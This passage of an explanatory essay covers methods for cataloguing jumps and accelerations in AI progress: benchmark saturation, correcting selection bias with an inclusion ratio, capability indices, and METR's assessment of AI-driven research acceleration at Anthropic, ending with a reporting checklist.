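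Many benchmarks may be in this position. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. By their index, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

The index starts with the gap between the best model and the fifth best, and divides it by the gap one would expect from chance alone, which is larger for smaller tests:

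R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

If the five models have the same score, R is zero and the index is 1. Saturation counts as high when the index is at least 0.7, which means R is below about 0.6.

The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions in a benchmark, which ranges from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands. They used the square root of that number to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating. On a test of 1,000 questions where the top models score about 90 percent, this makes saturation high if the top five are within 4.5 points of one another. With the full number of questions, they would have to be within about 0.8 points. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, but the ranking from most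 to least saturated changed little, so the ranking is more useful to a cataloger than the count.

A benchmark can also look saturated when scores are far below the maximum, because the study uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all score 30 percent can produce this result. Akhtar and colleagues prefer to call that stagnation, and note that a new kind of model can end it, as happened with models that reason at length. They acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart. A stagnant benchmark has a long flat stretch but plenty of room for scores to rise. If they then rise, the years formula will produce an enormous number, as it did for matrix multiplication. A catalog that closed during the flat stretch would have recorded no jump.

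Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high in 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old, though the trend in the index was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show much. The study covers benchmarks that developers used or researchers cited often, mostly in reports up to November 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

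When scores on a benchmark get close to the maximum, researchers move to a harder one. A jump that happens around the move can be missing from the record of either benchmark, because scores on the old one have too little room to rise and the new one has no earlier trend for comparison. This alone could be a good argument that catalogs undercount recent AI jumps. The problem affects famous benchmarks most, since researchers put more effort into raising scores on them.

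Changing the unit recovers some of the range a series loses near the top of its scale. Suppose the error on a test fell from 7 to 5 percent last year and falls to 1 percent this year. In points, this year's gain equals two years of progress at last year's rate, so it is one year ahead of trend. If the trend is instead for the error to fall by the same percentage each year, the gain equals 4.8 years of progress and is 3.8 years ahead. The percentage is usually the better measure near the top of a scale, but it stops working once most of the remaining error comes from mistakes in the test's own answers, and a cataloger should end the series before that point.

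She can also calculate how large a discontinuity each series had room to show before each new record. A series that never had room for a ten-year discontinuity isn't evidence that jumps are rare. Suppose that 5 of 50 series have a substantial discontinuity and 20 of the others never had room for one. The share with a jump is 10 percent of the whole catalog but 17 percent of the series that could have shown one. She has to measure the room before each record, because measuring it afterward would exclude benchmarks that a jump had filled.

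## Correcting the count and reporting it

Once the researcher has decided whether each series in her catalog jumped, she can calculate the share that did. That share will still be too high if series with jumps were more likely to come to her attention. If she can estimate how much more likely they were, she can correct the share with simple algebra.

### The correction

Let k be the inclusion ratio, p the true share of series in the candidate pool that jump, and s the share in the catalog. In a pool of N series, pN have a jump and (1 − p)N don't. If a series without a jump has a chance c of entering the catalog, a series with a jump has a chance kc. The catalog should therefore contain about pNkc series with jumps and (1 − p)Nc without. N and c cancel when we work out the share with jumps:

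s = pk ÷ (pk + 1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

Because N and c have dropped out, the researcher needs to know only k, not how big the pool is or how thoroughly she searched it. She can divide the number of jumping series by k and recalculate the percentage. The plumber had 40 leaking houses and 38 dry ones in his records, with an inclusion ratio of 20. Dividing 40 by 20 gives 2 leaking houses, which makes a total of 40 with the 38 dry ones. Two out of 40 is 5 percent, the true figure for the town.

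For the 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends that had a large, robust discontinuity, the correction gives:

| Inclusion ratio k | True share | Range after allowing for the small sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 32 to 64% |
| 1 | 32% | 19 to 47% |
| 3 | 14% | 7 to 23% |
| 5.4 | 8% | 4 to 14% |
| 8 | 6% | 3 to 10% |

The last column gives a 95 percent confidence interval. It is probably too narrow, because it treats the 38 trends as independent even though several of them share an event.

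An inclusion ratio below 1 means that series with jumps are less likely to be in the catalog than series without them. That could happen if the compilers mostly gather famous benchmarks, on which the work of many researchers has already made progress smoother.

In the AI Impacts trends, 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, and the correction applies to this figure too. Among trends with at least one such jump, the share was 4.9 percent. If only 14 percent of all trends have such a jump, instead of 32 percent, the 1.4 percent falls in proportion to about 0.6 percent, or one new data point in 160. This assumes that the catalog's trends with jumps are typical of all trends with jumps. They may not be, because people are more likely to suggest a technology that jumped several times.

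A single k is a simplification, because people remember a thousand-year jump better than a fifteen-year one. The researcher can instead use a different k for each size of jump. In a catalog of 100 series with the AI Impacts proportions, 32 have a large, robust jump, 21 have only a smaller or less certain one, and 47 have none. If k is 8 for the first group and 2 for the second, the adjusted counts are 4, 10.5 and 47. Series with large, robust jumps then make up about 6.5 percent of the pool, and those with only smaller or less certain jumps make up about 17 percent. The second group is less common than the first in the catalog but well over twice as common in the pool.

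### What 8 percent would imply

The correction can also run backwards. If the true share is 8 percent, the figure that Sempere's sample suggested, then k must be:

k = (0.32 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 × 0.68) ≈ 5.4

So a technology with a large jump would have been about five times as likely to be in the AI Impacts catalog as one without. That ratio is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of k, because the 8 percent depends partly on a guess and partly on the 32 percent itself.

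The two percentages are also shares of different things. AI Impacts counted trends, and Sempere counted technologies, each of which may have several trends. Suppose every technology has two trends, and jumps in one are independent of jumps in the other. If 8 percent of technologies have at least one jump, only about 4.1 percent of trends do, and k is 11. If the two trends always jump together, 8 percent of trends jump and k is 5.4. Real technologies are somewhere in between. Before applying the correction to two studies, a researcher has to convert both percentages to the same unit, and the conversion can double k.

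### Estimating the inclusion ratio

Nobody has measured k for a catalog of jumps. The most direct way to measure it is to compare suggested series with a random draw from the same pool. The researcher picks a pool that she can list, such as the frozen Papers With Code archive, and draws fifty usable series at random. She also asks people to name benchmarks in the archive that they think belong in a catalog of jumps. Someone who doesn't know which list each series came from then checks them all for discontinuities.

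Suppose 5 of the 50 random series have a jump, and so do 16 of 40 suggested ones. The ratio of jumping to non-jumping series is 5 to 45 in the random draw and 16 to 24 in the suggestions, so:

k = (16 ÷ 24) ÷ (5 ÷ 45) = 6

With samples this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 18. It is wide mainly because the random draw contained only five jumps, and a larger draw would be the easiest way to narrow it.

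Estimating k this way is useful for catalogs whose pool can't be listed. For the pool used to estimate it, the random draw already gives the true share. AI Impacts, for instance, asked people for examples from the whole history of technology, and a k measured on AI benchmarks would at least replace a guess about how people make suggestions. People may have a different bias when they recall steamship crossings than when they recall language tests, so I would trust the estimate less the further a catalog's subject is from AI.

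Two teams that collect series independently can estimate k without a list of the pool, with a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and count the marked fish in a second catch. If the first catch is 30 fish and 12 of the 20 fish in the second are marked, then the first catch took about 60% of the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 50.

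The researchers do this once for series with jumps and once for series without:

| Invented example | Team A | Team B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series with a jump | 30 | 20 | 12 | 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 |
| Series without | 40 | 50 | 4 | 40 × 50 ÷ 4 = 500 |

Team A found 60 percent of the series with jumps and 8 percent of the others, so its inclusion ratio is 7.5. Jumps appear in 30 of the 70 series in its catalog, or 43 percent, while the estimated true share is 50 of 550, or 9 percent.

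The correction depends on the two teams searching independently, which is its weak point. If both teams read the same popular histories, they will find the same famous jumps. The overlap will then be too large, which makes the estimated number of jumping series and the corrected share too low. The overlap among series without jumps may also be so small that a few series change the result. With 8 series in common instead of 4, the corrected share would be 17 percent, and with 2 it would be 5 percent. The teams should work from different kinds of source, such as trade journals for one and museum catalogs for the other, and neither should start from a list of breakthroughs.

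Someone judging an old catalog usually can't do either of these things, but she can still report the true share for a range of k, explain why she chose that range, and work out the value of k at which her conclusion would change. If she would stop calling large jumps common once the true share fell below 10 percent, the 32 percent figure supports her conclusion only if k is under 4.2. Readers can then argue about whether jumping technologies were more than four times as likely to be suggested, which is much easier than arguing about whether a catalog is biased.

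### Choosing the series before the jumps

The other solution is to choose the series first and then wait for jumps. A jump that hasn't happened can't have influenced the choice, although the researcher may still favour fields where she expects one. The drawback is the wait, and models quickly reach top scores on AI benchmarks. A researcher who fixed a list of language tests in 2020 would have had almost none left with room for improvement by 2024.

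A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks on one scale, so that new tests can take over from old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They give each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

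The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A much weaker model scores close to 0 percent, and a much stronger one close to 100. The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

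On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83 and 93 percent on WinoGrande, a gain of 10 points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, they would score 6 and 61 percent, a gain of 55 points. Someone compiling a catalog would therefore report a modest step or a leap depending on which benchmark they picked, even though the index rises by 1.05 in both cases.

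Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the method works without a score for every model on every benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and got very similar results when they changed that rule. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The capability scores agreed well with METR's measure of how long a task a model can finish.

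The scale assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't true. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The method can also count the same evidence twice. If somebody split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would have double the weight in the index, though the models hadn't changed. A catalog of jumps has the same problem when it includes near-copies of a measure.

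An index can change over time unless its makers freeze it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. At 14 points a year, that is less than a month of progress, so it hardly matters for a ten-year threshold but could matter for a threshold of a few months. They also report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra and above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted, but note that this is just one data point. A cataloger using the index should save a dated copy and record which version each entry came from.

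### Testing for acceleration

An index can also show changes of pace that a list of discontinuities misses. Ho and colleagues tested how well their method detects these changes by simulating histories in which AI progress suddenly doubled in pace, adding random noise, and looking for a bend in the line. With moderate noise, they could detect the doubling within two or three months if all models had sped up.

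Ho and colleagues also simulated histories with no change of pace, and their method reported an acceleration in 38 percent of them on average. Suppose a researcher checks 100 periods, 20 of which contain a real doubling of pace, and detects 18 of those. At that rate she would also get about 30 false alarms from the other 80, so fewer than two in five of the accelerations she found would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a positive result as a reason to look further.

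On the real data they found a bend in about April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the threshold of 2 they had set. The bend came several months before the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for faster progress.

Epoch AI ran a more careful test in April 2026 using four measures: its Capabilities Index, METR's task lengths, an index made from several mathematics benchmarks, and one made from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

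A flexible curve can always be made to fit past results, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. They had chosen the six-month period before comparing the curves. They also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. One of the four spreads each gain evenly over the days between records, because companies that release models more often can otherwise look as if they are progressing faster.

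On the three measures where progress had sped up, separate lines for models with and without reasoning fit best. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well but would be far apart in a few years, so the test can't be used to predict how fast progress will be then. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models get only five tries at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

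The measures overlap, which weakens the agreement among three of the four. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that Ho and colleagues also used to build their scale. The curve that did best also depended on hindsight, because nobody in 2023 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Testing on unseen results reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its cause, because several curves that don't account for reasoning models also did better than the straight line.

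### The selection that remains

Fixing the series in advance keeps people from choosing benchmarks for a catalog because they jumped, but it doesn't correct for which benchmarks get built. The three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's test mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can train models on such tasks by automatic trial and error, and researchers can easily build benchmarks from them, so the fields where progress is fastest may also be the ones with the most tests.

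The effect could be large. Suppose tasks with checkable answers speed up by 2.5 times and other tasks don't speed up at all. An index that averaged them would show an acceleration of 2.1 times if checkable tasks had three quarters of the weight, and 1.4 times if they had one quarter.

Researchers also drop benchmarks. Epoch AI had to exclude saturated ones because they don't span a wide range of models. Few models do well on new benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those are. The problem seems to be getting worse at the top end. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports METR's latest tests of public models, adds in its title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

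Selection bias is hardest to correct when it comes from what developers keep private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best look so far at a leading company's unpublished data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on an AI news website, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

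The measurement behind this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, describes it as combining internal and external benchmarks. The result depends on who is in the comparison:

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
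| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. By AI Impacts' measure, 1.9 years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of about eleven months, so a catalog with a ten-year threshold would leave out what may be the most important change of pace in the field.

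The same history can enter a catalog as one jump or as a steeper trend, depending on whether the compiler has data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI), points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and makes that interpretation hard to defend.

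Including unreleased models can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose an index rises by a steady 14 points a year and the company finishes each model three months before releasing it. If a researcher dates the older models by their release and the newest by when the company finished it, the last year of her series will contain fifteen months of progress. It will show a gain of 17.5 points, a quarter more than the actual yearly gain. Dating every model the same way avoids this error.

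Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. METR was allowed to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

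The redactions affect claims about causes most. METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, calls the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She hadn't seen the unredacted version, and she notes that the reasons for crediting AI were redacted. A catalog could fairly record the acceleration with its range and mark the cause as "METR's judgement, evidence not public".

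Secondhand accounts have already changed the comparison. Cotra compares the past year with the twelve months before it, while Bot Mutiny gives a nineteen-month baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as it was a year ago. All three are reasonable summaries, but a cataloger who copied the wrong one would start her trend at the wrong point.

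A company's publications can overstate or understate its progress. Product launches favour flattering benchmarks, but a company may be more cautious in a report about risk. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had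 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An estimate of 1.97 and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 1.95 both fall below a threshold of two, but by far less than the uncertainty in either. A catalog that recorded only accelerations of at least twofold would omit both and look like evidence that little had happened. Catalogs should include estimates with their ranges, whether or not they pass the threshold.

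### A reporting checklist

A catalog should come with enough information for a reader to redo the count with different choices. It should report:

1. The pool: where the series came from, on what date the researcher fixed the list, what counts as one series, and whether anyone suggested a series because it had jumped.
2. The exclusions: how many series dropped out at each step and why, including those with too few records, those that never had room for a jump, and those that depend on private data.
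3. The failed imports: every field where someone seriously tried the imported method, with the date and result of the latest fair comparison, and a separate count of fields where nobody could tell.
4. The baselines: who the people were, how many took the test and under what conditions, and which existing technique the new method had to beat.
5. The endpoints and unit: the first and last points of each trend, the shape of the trend, the version of any index, and whether dates refer to a model's completion or its release.
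6. The inclusion ratio: an estimate with its uncertainty, or a range and the reason for it.
7. The result under each alternative, in one table.

For the last item, take the researcher who drew fifty usable benchmarks at random from the Papers With Code archive and found jumps in five. Her table might look like this, with invented figures:

| Choice | Series with a jump | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule: ten-year threshold, latest steady trend | 5 of 50 | 10% |
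| Only series that had room for a ten-year jump | 5 of 30 | 17% |
| Hundred-year threshold | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Trend measured from the first record | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Main rule, inclusion ratio between 0.5 and 2 | – | 5 to 18% |

The last row is necessary even for a random draw, because the five-record rule may itself select on the outcome. The main rule comes first because she wrote it down before seeing any of the curves.
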